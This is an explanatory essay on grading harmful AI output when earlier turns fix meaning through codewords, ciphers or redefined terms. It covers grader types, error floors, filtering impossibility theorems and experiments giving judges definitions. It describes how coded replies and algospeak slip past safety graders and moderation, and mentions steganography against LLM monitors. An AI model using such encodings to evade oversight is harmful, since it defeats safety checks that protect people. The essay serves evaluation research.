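# Grading harmful AI output when earlier context fixes what the words mean

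## What a grader sees, and how context changes what a text means

Developers and outside researchers test a language model's safety by sending it large numbers of requests, many of them harmful, and checking its responses. An automated grader is a program that does this checking. It takes in text and returns a label, usually safe or harmful. In red teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful output from a model, researchers usually publish the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader counted as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found this rate in 66 of them.

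Grading is harder when a reply looks harmless but an earlier message has given its words another meaning. The label then depends on how much of the conversation the grader receives and how well the grader understands it.

Researchers automate grading because of the volume of replies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report released with the model) describes harmful and benign test requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, plus long conversations with a simulated user. The suite on influence operations alone has 160 such conversations, and Anthropic repeats much of this testing for each new model. People can label far fewer replies by hand. *What Counts as Attack Success?* has human labels for only half of its output, 1,040 replies, all labelled by one author. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI uses language models as graders and reports "not_unsafe", the share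 of replies that did not break its policy. Its card for GPT-5.6 uses the same measure.

### Three kinds of grader

The crudest kind of grader is refusal-phrase matching, in which a script searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal and records a successful attack if it finds none. The 37-entry list that Wan and colleagues tested includes "I cannot" and "unethical", but also "never" and "is not", so a helpful cookery answer containing "never boil the juice" would count as a refusal. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scored graders from 0 to 1 on whether they ranked harmful replies above harmless ones. Two of the three string-matching methods scored 0.000 and the third 0.005, partly because "illegal", which they treat as a sign of refusal, appeared in about 15% of the harmful replies. Even so, 14 of the 76 reviewed papers used phrase matching.

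A guard model is a classifier trained specifically to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Trained classifiers appear in 39 of the 76 papers, most often Meta's Llama Guard. A judge is a general language model with a grading prompt, which can range from a one-line request for a harm score to a page of rules. Judges appear in 35 papers. The counts overlap because many studies combine methods. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes judges as the primary tool for evaluation at scale.

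Graders of the same kind can receive different text. Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on the same replies. The phrase list, OpenAI's moderation service and one of the four judge prompts received only the reply, which is output-only grading. The other five also received the request. None received earlier turns; one judge prompt has a slot for the chat history, but here it held a single request. The request slot held the attacker's goal in plain words, which may differ from the message the model received. If the reply is in code, a judge given the plain goal still lacks the information that connects the two.

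Guard models also vary in how much of the conversation they see. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, anyone using Llama Guard 4 to grade a reply must include the user's message as "important context". The template can hold several turns, but the model is instructed to judge only the last message. Qwen3Guard, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), also takes the dialogue so far and labels the latest query or reply. It has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness may depend on context, but "context" there mostly means the application and its policy rather than earlier messages. GLiGuard, a much smaller guard model described by Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues in *GLiGuard* (2026), takes a prompt, a response, or a single prompt-response pair.

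Length limits are easy to overlook, and they can also hide context from a judge that is given the prompt. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) includes a refusal judge that receives at most the first 600 characters of the prompt and the first 1,000 of the response. If the sentence that explains a codeword is at character 700 of the prompt, the judge doesn't see it.

### Four ways that earlier text fixes meaning

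Suppose a company's policy bans only lemonade recipes, which stand in here for real harm. A user opens a conversation by saying that "blue soup" will mean lemonade from now on, and the model agrees. Several messages later, the user asks how to make blue soup. The model tells the user to mix one part juice and one part syrup with four parts cold water, and to serve the blue soup over ice. This reply is harmful under the policy, even though it never mentions lemons.

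"Blue soup" is a codeword, a word or phrase that stands for something else because earlier text says so. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat on the gaming platform, distinguishes codewords from altered spellings, which still look something like the original word. Understanding a codeword depends on the earlier messages and a shared interpretation of them. Slang is similar. The cybercrime jargon in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) is also obscure to outsiders, but a whole community uses it, so a grader could in principle have learned it in training, which is not possible for the meaning "blue soup" has in one private conversation.

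A cipher does the same thing to the whole text. The conversation sets a rule for rewriting letters or words, and the lemonade recipe is then written as a string that means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the rule.

Earlier text can also redefine a term that already has a meaning. For example, two people might agree that "soup" now covers any cold drink with fruit in it. The line between redefined terms and codewords is fuzzy, but a redefined term usually has a strong ordinary meaning that the grader has to set aside. Redefinition can also make a reply look worse than it is. If the conversation has defined "lemonade" as tomato soup, a reply full of the word "lemonade" is harmless under the policy, but a grader that reads only the reply will probably flag it.

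The last way is for a reference to build up over several turns, with no definition and no single message that contains it. For example, the user discusses three drinks, rules out two, and writes "do the other one, for ten people", and the model replies "double everything and add more ice". *Calling the Bluff* (2026) includes a test set with 60 pairs of dialogues of this kind. Both dialogues in a pair end with the same message, but the earlier turns make one harmful and the other benign.

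All four give a word or string a context-fixed meaning, one that it has only because of the earlier text. Self-contained encodings, such as base64, can be decoded without that text. Base64 rewrites data in an alphabet of 64 characters by a public rule, which a reader who recognises it can reverse. A grader that fails on base64 lacks the skill to decode it, but even a skilled grader may fail on a private cipher because it lacks the information. A simple enough cipher is effectively self-contained for a grader that can break it by trial and error.

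### The blue soup reply under four arrangements

A competent grader who sees only the reply finds a recipe for a cold, sweet drink with a silly name, which could be limeade. Under a policy that bans only lemonade, the sensible label is "safe", but it is wrong. Reading the reply more carefully would not help, because the deciding fact is missing from it. Refusal-phrase matching would correctly label the reply "unsafe" because it contains no refusal, but it would give a recipe for tomato soup the same label.

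Adding the last request helps less than one might expect. The grader can now see that the recipe answers "how do I make blue soup?", but it still can't see what the codewords were defined to mean in an earlier turn. A request-and-reply grader counts as context-aware, but it is about as poorly equipped to judge such codewords as an output-only grader.

The whole conversation contains the definition, but the grader may not use it. Alloula and colleagues split judging into two steps, *f*(*x* | *s*) = *g*(*h*(*x*), *s*). The inner step *h* determines what the text *x* is about and how severe it is, and the outer step *g* applies the safety policy *s* to that result. For blue soup, *g* is trivial because a full lemonade recipe breaks the lemonade rule. All the difficulty is in *h*, where the grader has to find one sentence near the start of the conversation and still apply it at the end.

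With a glossary, the grader *h* receives the reply and one extra line that defines blue soup as lemonade. Alloula and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented slang word for alcohol, "alky", which a judge receives together with its definition. The input stays short and the definition can't get lost. But whoever writes the glossary has to know that there is a code, and while researchers who built the test know this, the operator of a deployed filter generally doesn't. A glossary can also become outdated. If the user switched "blue soup" to mean limeade halfway through, a glossary taken from the first message would make a harmless reply look harmful.

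### Counting the errors

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful output that the grader labels safe. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless output that it labels harmful. Write *H* for the harmful outputs that the grader flags, *M* for its misses, *F* for its false alarms and *N* for all attempts. Then:

- precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is *H* / (*H* + *F*);
- recall, the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, is *H* / (*H* + *M*);
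- the attack success rate is (*H* + *F*) / *N*.

The counts below come from Wan and colleagues and cover five of their eight graders on the 1,040 replies with human labels. The annotator marked 48 of those replies as successful attacks, a true rate of 4.6%. Precision, recall and the pooled success rates are calculated from the counts.

| Grader | Text it receives | Harmful, flagged | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
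|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | reply | 41 | 7 | 27 | 60% | 85% | 6.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | reply | 13 | 35 | 45 | 22% | 27% | 5.6% |
| Judge, 1–5 scale, no criteria | reply | 32 | 16 | 16 | 67% | 67% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | request and reply | 45 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 94% | 6.3% |
| Judge, yes/no, stated criteria | request and reply | 39 | 9 | 8 | 83% | 81% | 4.5% |

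The 1–5 judge's attack success rate exactly matches the true rate even though the judge misses a third of the harmful replies, because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancel. A correct attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a grader is correct. When harm is rare, even a low false alarm rate can greatly reduce precision. Phrase matching wrongly flagged under 3% of the 992 harmless replies, but those made up 40% of everything it flagged.

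The graders in the table differ in more than whether they see the request, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of seeing it. The replies were also ordinary and uncoded. Many of OpenAI Moderation's false alarms, for instance, were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, and the text of the reply was enough to show that it was a refusal. The human labels come from a single annotator, so the "true rate" is the rate under one person's written criterion.

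### Compliance and harmful consequence

A grader may check whether the model did what the request asked or whether the result could cause harm, and graders often don't say which. Wan and colleagues call these instruction compliance and harmful consequence, and their criterion weighs the two by severity. For weapons or hacking, a reply that agrees and supplies steps counts as a success even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the text must plausibly do harm, so an obvious joke does not count.

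Yang and colleagues call a reply harmful only if it is unsafe when read together with the prompt, relevant to the prompt, and useful for the prompt's goal. Judges have trouble with the last condition. One widely used judge prompt includes an explicit rule that an empty promise of help is safe, yet the judge gave such replies an average score of 0.961, where 1 is harmful.

A refusal can lead a grader to mark a harmful response as safe. GLiGuard has an optional rule that changes the verdict on a response to safe when it detects a refusal. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request but then gave closely related practical detail, and Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many of these replies. A rule like GLiGuard's would mark any of them as safe if it detected the refusal. Some judge prompts avoid this problem by treating refusal and safety as separate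 questions. The prompt in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) has a yes-or-no question for each of refusal, safety and helpfulness.

Codes further separate the question of whether the model complied from the question of what its reply enables. If the user asked for blue soup and got blue soup, a grader that sees only the last exchange can tell that the model complied, but not whether anyone can now make lemonade. A grader that gives more weight to compliance will tend to flag coded replies whatever they mean, while one that gives more weight to consequences will tend to pass them.

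The model may also lose track of the definition and give a recipe for actual soup. That reply would be harmless, but counting it as a safe refusal would credit the model with caution it didn't show. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) labels this outcome separately, as a failure of comprehension. Its judges receive the plain original request, the transformed version and the response, and choose between that label, harmful compliance, a safe response and too little evidence to tell.

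## What theory says about grading an output alone

The blue soup recipe is harmful in a conversation where blue soup means lemonade and harmless in one where it means limeade. The text is identical, so an output-only grader has to give it the same label both times and will be wrong once.

### The error floor

Write *p* for P(harmful | output), the share of an output's occurrences that are harmful in context. A grader that labels the output safe is wrong with probability *p*, and one that labels it harmful is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Its error on that output is therefore at least

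min( P(harmful | output), P(harmless | output) ).

Suppose a test produces 100 identical copies of the recipe, and 30 of them come from conversations about lemonade. Labeling every copy "safe" misses those 30, and labeling every copy "harmful" causes 70 false alarms. Flagging copies at random doesn't help, because a grader that flags each copy with probability *q* makes 30(1 − *q*) + 70*q* = 30 + 40*q* errors on average, which is lowest when *q* = 0.

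Statisticians call this floor, averaged over all inputs, the Bayes error. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula as the expected value of 1 minus the probability of the most likely label. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing pupils' mistakes in algebra, contains a proof of the floor for a single input. Its problem is similar because two different misunderstandings can lead a pupil to the same wrong answer.

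Averaging over a larger test can make the minimum error rate look harmless. If the 100 copies are part of a test of 1,000 outputs, and the wording of the other 900 settles their labels, the lowest possible error rate is 3%. But the grader that achieves it misses every disguised lemonade recipe. If one miss counts as much as *c* false alarms, labeling all the copies "safe" carries a penalty of 30*c* and labeling them "harmful" carries a penalty of 70, so flagging them is better once *c* exceeds 7/3. That catches the 30 harmful copies but also flags the 70 harmless ones, because the grader still can't tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

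The value of *p* depends on both the recipe and the mix of conversations. In a red-teaming test where nearly every prompt is an attack, *p* might be 0.95, and a grader that flags the recipe is wrong 5% of the time. On a public service where almost everyone who mentions blue soup means soup, *p* might be 0.001, and the same grader is wrong 99.9% of the time. If a test contains only harmful conversations, the error floor is zero and a grader that flags everything gets a perfect score. To expose that grader, a test needs harmless conversations that lead to the same outputs.

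Long replies rarely repeat word for word, and their wording often gives clues to what they mean. The proportions of juice, syrup and water, for example, might suggest lemonade to a grader familiar with drink recipes. Such clues push *p* towards 0 or 1 and lower the floor, and a better grader can use more of them. The floor is the error that remains after the grader has used every clue in the text.

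Context reduces the lowest possible number of errors by splitting the copies into groups. A grader that sees the definition can separate the 30 harmful copies from the 70 harmless ones and make no errors. Partial context may remove some of the errors. Suppose the user's last message splits the copies into a group of 40 with 27 harmful ones and a group of 60 with 3. The best labels then give 13 false alarms and 3 misses, or 16 errors instead of 30. But if all 100 conversations end with the same request, seeing that request doesn't help separate the copies, and the minimum stays at 30. The best possible grader never does worse with more context, because it can ignore what it doesn't need, but a real judge might.

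Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, state a similar result for AI agents, which act through tools such as email. Whether forwarding a message to an outside address is harmful depends on whether the company trusts that address. They claim that a classifier without access to such facts will miss some harmful actions. This isn't quite right, because a classifier that flags every action misses none, though it raises many false alarms. The two-sided bound avoids this problem.

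They also point out that a classifier may have information without being able to use it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that encrypted text, similarly, can retain its information about a label and still be useless to a reader who can't decode it. The formal results on filtering cover both missing information and information that the grader can't extract.

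### Rice's theorem and outputs that are programs

The best-known of these results come from Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*. They study filters, which are graders that let permissible text through and replace anything else with a refusal. A rule about what is permissible can be syntactic, such as a ban on certain words, or semantic, such as a ban on explaining how to do something illegal. Their impossibility results are about semantic rules.

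One argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code looks, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Does only things the provider allows" is one of these properties, so if a model can output programs, no filter can correctly sort all of them into permissible and impermissible.

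In this argument, the filter has the complete text of the program, and the user needs only a computer to run it, not a secret key. More context would therefore not remove the difficulty.

The theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not technically apply to real computers and bounded text. They cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right about every program, so it allows a grader that is right about 99.9% of the programs in a particular test.

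The theory applies even less directly to ordinary prose, such as a lemonade recipe, because prose isn't run as a program. Glukhov and colleagues connect the theory to prose through the prompt. A user can give the model step-by-step instructions for transforming text, and a filter may be unable to predict the result without carrying them out. This matters for a filter that has to decide before the model replies, but an evaluator grades after the model has carried out the instructions and can read the result.

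### Codes that the filter does not know

Glukhov and colleagues' other argument is closer to the case where context fixes meaning. Let *g* be an invertible transformation, a rule for rewriting text that another rule, *g*⁻¹, undoes exactly. By their definition, which they call the invariance of semantic censorship, a filter that treats a text *x* as impermissible must also treat *g*(*x*) as impermissible, assuming the recipient knows *g*⁻¹.

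The condition about the recipient matters because whether an output is permissible can depend on who receives it. For example, only someone with the key can read an enciphered lemonade recipe. This condition fits a policy about harmful consequences, where what counts is what the reader can do with the text.

The theorem covers texts up to some maximum length, which makes it more realistic than the argument from Rice's theorem. It assumes that the model can apply any transformation the user describes, and that the user may have an arbitrary rule for reversing it that the filter does not know. Under these assumptions, either no text is permissible or every text is.

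A toy version shows how the proof works. Suppose a model can give only three replies: a lemonade recipe, a soup recipe and a weather report. The policy bans the lemonade recipe. One possible code swaps the lemonade recipe with the soup recipe. A user with that code reads the soup recipe as a lemonade recipe, so by invariance the filter must block it. Another possible code swaps the lemonade recipe with the weather report, so the filter must block the weather report too. If the filter can't tell which code the user has, it must block all three replies or allow all three. The full proof applies the same argument to any finite set of texts, since some invertible rule always maps a banned text onto a permitted one.

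The theorem's weak point is the step from "the user may know this code" to "the filter must block the text". A probabilistic grader would estimate how likely the code is. If one weather report in a million is a disguised lemonade recipe, calling weather reports safe is wrong one time in a million, which is no reason to give up on grading. The theorem can be read as an extreme case of the error floor, in which any chance of harm, however small, is enough to ban a text.

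In practice, some outputs are much more likely than others to be coded. A user has to choose a code before seeing the reply, and Glukhov and colleagues note that an attacker would usually not know which outputs the filter permits. Most simple rewriting rules turn a recipe into gibberish rather than a plausible weather report, so gibberish after a suspicious request is quite likely to be a code, while a fluent weather report almost never is. Codewords are harder to spot because they leave the rest of the text fluent.

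The assumption about the model's ability was doubtful in 2023, when, as the paper notes, language models often made arithmetic mistakes. A model that can run code satisfies it for any transformation with a short program. The theorem best fits meanings set by an invertible rule, such as a cipher, or a codeword or redefined term if the two meanings simply swap places. It fits "Double everything and add more ice" less well, because much of the content is in the earlier turns and no rule applied to the reply alone would recover it. The error floor still applies to this case, since it depends only on the same text being harmful in some conversations and harmless in others.

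Glukhov and colleagues did not consider "global" methods, which use the user's input and the model's output together, and they state that the strict result for outputs would not apply to such methods. Global methods would still face undecidability, and a user could still collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them later. Glukhov and colleagues also left out methods that read a model's internal activations. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), a detector of that kind still recognised malicious prompts when the model's output was in a simple cipher, although with slightly less confidence.

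### A filter that sees the prompt and still fails

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that an output filter can fail even when it receives both the prompt and the answer, because it lacks computing power. Missing context is therefore not the only obstacle to filtering outputs.

They prove that for every language model *M*, there is another model *M′* and a standard of harm that counts the outputs of *M′* as harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell these outputs from those of *M*. *M′* takes about as long to run as *M*. The formal version of the theorem requires the outputs of *M* to be sufficiently varied. On those outputs, the new standard of harm almost always agrees with the old one, so the result doesn't come from declaring everything harmful.

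The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a long, preset time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. The formal theorem uses a 1996 puzzle that involves repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two secret primes. Nobody has proved that the squarings must happen one after another, but decades of cryptographic experience support it. A quantum computer could break this puzzle. Ball and colleagues mention newer puzzles that might resist quantum computers, but leave open whether their proof can use them.

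An "efficient" filter may run longer than the model by any polynomial factor. In the formal statement, the model's running time is polynomial in a security parameter λ, and the result holds against filters that run for up to 2^(ελ) steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Squaring the filter's running time would therefore not make it succeed once λ is large.

Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about filters that see only the prompt. The filter's time budget matters much more there, because the theorem assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. A prompt filter with as much time as the model could repeat the model's computation and get the same result, but running it would take about as much compute as running the model.

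More computation doesn't help the output filter in this setting because an oracle decides what is harmful, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. Ball and colleagues compare the oracle to nature, which determines whether an answer is harmful when someone acts on it. Their example is a complex business plan that saves money by quietly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They add that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

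Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that if a filter could compute the oracle's answer, the oracle would itself be a filter. The theorem therefore needs a task that is hard for the filter but not for the oracle. It also changes both the model and the definition of harm. In Villa and colleagues' framework, a model like *M′* would fail the basic requirement of behaving as specified when nobody is attacking it. The theorem is therefore about an untrustworthy model rather than an ordinary one that follows a user's silly naming rule.

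Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their prompt theorem behaves in a contrived way, and their output theorem adapts the same technique. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often become real, citing the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. That is a fair reason for the designer of a safeguard to worry, but a weaker reason to distrust a grader's verdict on blue soup, where anyone who knows the definition can recognise the harm in seconds.

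### Algospeak and the cost of being understood

The theorems assume that a code has no drawback for the people who use it, but in public writing some readers won't understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) builds a formal model around this drawback. Algospeak is wording that people deliberately alter so that human readers still follow it but automated moderation does not flag it. The model borrows from the linguist Herbert Clark, who treated conversation as a joint activity that relies on common ground, the knowledge that participants share. In his terms, readers are the addressees and the moderation system is a bystander.

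Let *d* measure how far a writer has altered a text from its plain form. *U*(*d*) is the share of readers in some community who recover the meaning, and *D*(*d*) is the probability that the detector flags the text. Both fall as *d* rises. Fillies and colleagues model understanding as an S-shaped curve:

*U*(*d*) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(α(*d* − β))).

α sets how steeply understanding drops, and β is the level of alteration at which half the readers no longer understand the text. The Majority Understandable Modulation point is the level, averaged over many texts, at which fewer than half still understand. A writer who wants a large audience and no moderation would choose the *d* that maximises *U*(*d*)(1 − *D*(*d*)).

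Shared context enters through β. When α = 2 and a text is altered to level 4, about 12% of readers understand it in a community with β = 3, compared with about 88% in a community with more common ground, where β = 5. The detector receives the same text in both cases, so *D* does not change. The writer in the second community can therefore alter the text further, and the best balance between legibility and detection depends on the audience.

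To test the model, Fillies and colleagues altered 20 English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation using seven strategies at five levels, which gave 700 items. They then measured how well seven language models could classify the sentences as misinformation and, separately, reconstruct the altered words. Detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of language model and strategy, and reconstruction fell in 33. These results mostly support the basic premise, at least for language models used in place of human readers.

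A single codeword reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of correct reconstruction to about 40%, but the model still classified most sentences as misinformation until the third or fourth codeword (the paper's tables give thresholds of 2.7 and 3.7). In all seven models, understanding failed before detection did. A model can evidently flag a sentence without working out what its codewords mean, presumably because the remaining plain words reveal the topic. A grader that relies on such clues may judge coded text correctly, but it loses those clues when the surrounding words are innocent too.

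None of the models in this experiment received a definition of the codewords, and the experiment did not vary how much context they shared, so the data don't test the role the model assumes for β. The assumption is plausible. If it holds, nothing limits how obscure the wording can become in a private conversation. A user who has defined "blue soup" for a chatbot loses no readers by using the term, because the only other participant has the definition, so *U* stays near 1. But a grader that reads the definition shares the common ground and is no longer a bystander.

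### When the evaluator has the key

Someone who runs a safety test usually has much more information than the filters in these theorems. The evaluator has the prompt, because the test supplied it, and often the codeword list or cipher rule. The semantic censorship theorem assumes that the filter lacks the inverse rule, so it does not apply to a grader that has it. With that rule, the evaluator can decode the reply before grading it. Decoding also shows whether the model applied the cipher correctly, which matters because a reply that decodes to nonsense gives the user no usable instructions.

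The filtering theorem also mostly doesn't apply, because it covers only harm that the filter cannot recognise in a reasonable time, and test designers normally choose requests whose harmful answers an informed person can recognise. Exceptions include a long program with a subtle flaw and a plan whose consequences take months to appear. In these cases, an evaluator with the key might read every word in plain language and still not know whether the result is dangerous.

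All of these theorems describe worst cases. Großmann (2026), who is pessimistic about guarantees in general, likewise concedes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that related results on verifying alignment do not make every restricted case hard. A benchmark with a fixed set of prompts and a known code is a very restricted case.

Deployed filters have less information than graders, since a user might have agreed on a code outside the conversation. But if the definition appears in the conversation, a classifier that reads the whole exchange has access to it. The semantic censorship theorem is strongest against a filter that sees only one reply at a time, when users have agreed on their code elsewhere.

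The elementary bound applies to whatever mix of conversations a test contains, not just to the worst case. An evaluator who has the definition but gives the grader only the reply unnecessarily accepts the minimum of 30 errors in 100. Including the definition lowers that minimum to zero, though only testing can show whether a real grader gets close to it.

Sometimes an evaluator has to grade an output alone because the earlier context is missing. A transcript may begin after the message that defined the code. If researchers publish a dataset of replies without the prompts, anyone who regrades it later will see only the replies, even if the original team had every definition.

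## Experiments that give the judge a definition

A definition can lower the error floor to zero, but only if the judge uses it. Alloula and colleagues tested this on 13 judges. Ten are general language models, from the small Tiny Aya to GPT-5.2, and three are guard models: Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and GPT-OSS-safeguard. The newest came out in March 2026, so the set doesn't include today's strongest models.

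### New slang with and without an explanation

Their English test set, NovelPrompts, contains 194 user requests, 61 of them unsafe. Each request refers to an event, a new word, or a new sense of an old word that entered public use after July 2024. Training data for many of the judges stops around then. Annotators wrote the requests so that a reader who doesn't know the term can't tell whether the request is safe, and added a short explanation of each term. "Bombakhalas", for example, means something crazy that is about to finish. A second set, MultilingualPrompts, has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which depend on local knowledge.

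Each judge graded the requests with no explanation, with the right explanation, and with an explanation that belonged to a different request. The policy *s* stayed the same. Context sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the judge receives the extra text *c*:

Sens = (1/*N*) Σ 1{ *f*(*x*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ | *s*) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ | *s*) }

The term in braces counts 1 if the verdict on request *i* changes and 0 if it doesn't.

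Suppose a policy bans lemonade recipes and a test has ten requests, four of them harmful. Without explanations, a judge flags two harmful requests and one harmless one. With explanations, it flags a third harmful request and clears the harmless one. Two of the ten verdicts changed, so the sensitivity is 0.2. Sensitivity doesn't show whether the changes were right, so Alloula and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall as 2*H* / (2*H* + *F* + *M*), where *H* is the number of harmful requests flagged, *F* the number of harmless requests flagged, and *M* the number of harmful requests missed. F1 rises from 4/7 (0.57) to 6/7 (0.86). If the judge had instead stopped flagging one harmful request and flagged another harmless one, the sensitivity would still be 0.2, but F1 would have fallen to 2/7 (0.29).

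On NovelPrompts, the right explanation raised F1 by an average of 0.06, or about 10%, which implies that the typical judge went from roughly 0.60 to 0.66. Flagging all 194 requests as unsafe would score 0.48. If a judge had as many misses as false alarms, the average gain would mean catching about 40 of the 61 unsafe requests instead of 37. That is a small improvement, given that the explanation supplies the deciding fact. The remaining errors could come from judges ignoring the explanation, or from judges understanding the request but misapplying the policy, and F1 scores can't distinguish between the two.

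The effect also varied widely between judges. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the explanation than without it. Two weaker models, Command A and Llama 70B, caught up with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once they had the explanations. The explanations did not consistently help on MultilingualPrompts, probably because most judges could already interpret the regional terms.

Most verdicts stayed the same in both test sets. On MultilingualPrompts, judges kept their verdict on over 70% of requests, and on NovelPrompts they changed about twice as many. A judge that was right without the explanation should keep its verdict, so a low rate of change isn't a fault in itself. Some judges scored up to 0.67 on NovelPrompts with no explanation, either because the term had appeared in their training data or because the rest of the sentence made its meaning clear.

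Explanations that belonged to other requests barely moved F1, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to attach a glossary to every test item, including those that don't need one. But these mismatched explanations did change some verdicts, and the judges that changed most with the right explanation also tended to change most with the wrong one. Nemotron Safety Guard was the most sensitive judge in all four combinations of test set and explanation type, so high sensitivity partly reflects a tendency to change verdicts whether or not the explanation is relevant.

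### Priors about words

Alloula and colleagues explain these results with priors, meaning what the judge's training has led it to expect before it reads the explanation. The first step of judging assigns the text *x* a category and severity, *z*. Under the lemonade policy, *z* would be "lemonade, low" for a sentence about the history of lemonade and "lemonade, high" for a recipe. The judge starts with a prior *p*(*z* | *x*) over the possible values of *z*, and the explanation shifts it. If the prior is spread thinly over many values, a short explanation can shift it a lot.

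Some invented numbers show how much the prior can matter. Suppose a definition multiplies the odds of the coded reading, in this case "lemonade", by 100. If a made-up word starts with odds of 1 to 1 of meaning lemonade, the definition raises them to 100 to 1, a probability of 99%. The odds that "soup" means lemonade might start at 1 to 999. The same definition raises them to only 100 to 999, or about 9%, so the judge still reads the word as soup.

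Nobody has measured these odds inside a judge. Alloula and colleagues instead looked up how often each request's rarest word occurs in a large sample of web text. Judges changed their verdict more often when that word was rarer. About 25% of the words in NovelPrompts didn't occur in the sample at all, compared with about 3% in MultilingualPrompts, which fits the higher rate of changed verdicts on NovelPrompts. Word frequency is a rough proxy, though, because it is the same for every judge and doesn't show whether a common word has acquired a new sense.

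In a Chinese experiment reported in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 harmless-looking expressions with a toxic second meaning, such as "Android" for a person the speaker considers low-grade. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model to look up suspicious terms on the web before labelling a sentence, and a second version without the search tool. The version with search caught 92.86% of 490 toxic sentences, and the version without it caught 87.63%. Search helped mainly with terms the underlying model didn't already know, raising the share caught from 85.19% to 94.07%. For terms it already knew, the share rose from 90.71% to 91.73%.

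The version without search also got some verdicts right for the wrong reason. It flagged a sentence containing slang for "mentally ill" but explained the term as an insult to emotionally detached people. A test that records only the final label would miss this error. Like the main tests on NovelPrompts, this experiment graded sentences that people write, not model replies. Search works here because the public shares the new meanings, but it can't find the meaning of a codeword agreed in one private conversation.

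### When the word is already familiar

The codewords that worry safety evaluators are often ordinary words, which are the hardest to redefine according to the account above. NovelPrompts mostly explains terms the judges didn't know, but it also gives some common words new senses. The judges' behaviour on requests with these words fell into two clusters, one with some of the highest rates of change in the whole set and the other with no change.

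Alloula and colleagues give an example of each. In one request, "LeBron" is a sexual euphemism, and judges changed their verdict 38% of the time when they saw the explanation. The name makes little sense in that sentence if it means the basketball player, which may have made the new meaning easier to accept. In the other, a user asks why people online keep saying "learn Chinese", a taunt aimed at underperforming athletes, and no judge changed its verdict. This is weak evidence that judges ignore definitions of familiar words, because the question looks harmless on either reading and a judge that used the definition perfectly would also have kept its verdict. Alloula and colleagues suggest instead that the ordinary reading was too plausible for the judges to abandon.

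Experiments outside safety give clearer evidence. The Redefine task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gave a model a new meaning for a familiar symbol or word and then asked a simple question about it. For example, if π is redefined as 462, its first digit is 4. In every model series, the smallest model scored above chance, but in more than half of them the largest scored at or below chance. The task was based on the hypothesis that larger models are more likely to use the conventional meaning despite the new one.

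That trend has not held for the strongest recent models. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) reran 1,244 of the same items. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. The effect of giving a judge a glossary is therefore likely to depend heavily on which model is judging. This task is also easier than grading, because its questions are directly about the redefined word, whereas a judge has to apply the definition while deciding whether the text breaks a policy.

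Wu and Xiao also tested models without giving them definitions. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, using redefined common words, made-up words, and words in their usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25.3% for made-up words and 14.8% for words in their usual sense. GPT-6-astra's error rates were 36.5%, 12.7% and 4.2%, respectively. Unlike a made-up word, a redefined common word gives no sign that it needs explaining.

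Wu and Xiao had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer each question ten more times and took a majority vote, but 65% of its original errors on redefined common words remained. The model's stated confidence distinguished these errors from its correct answers no better than chance. If judges behave the same way, an evaluator who sends only the uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer will miss many of the coded replies.

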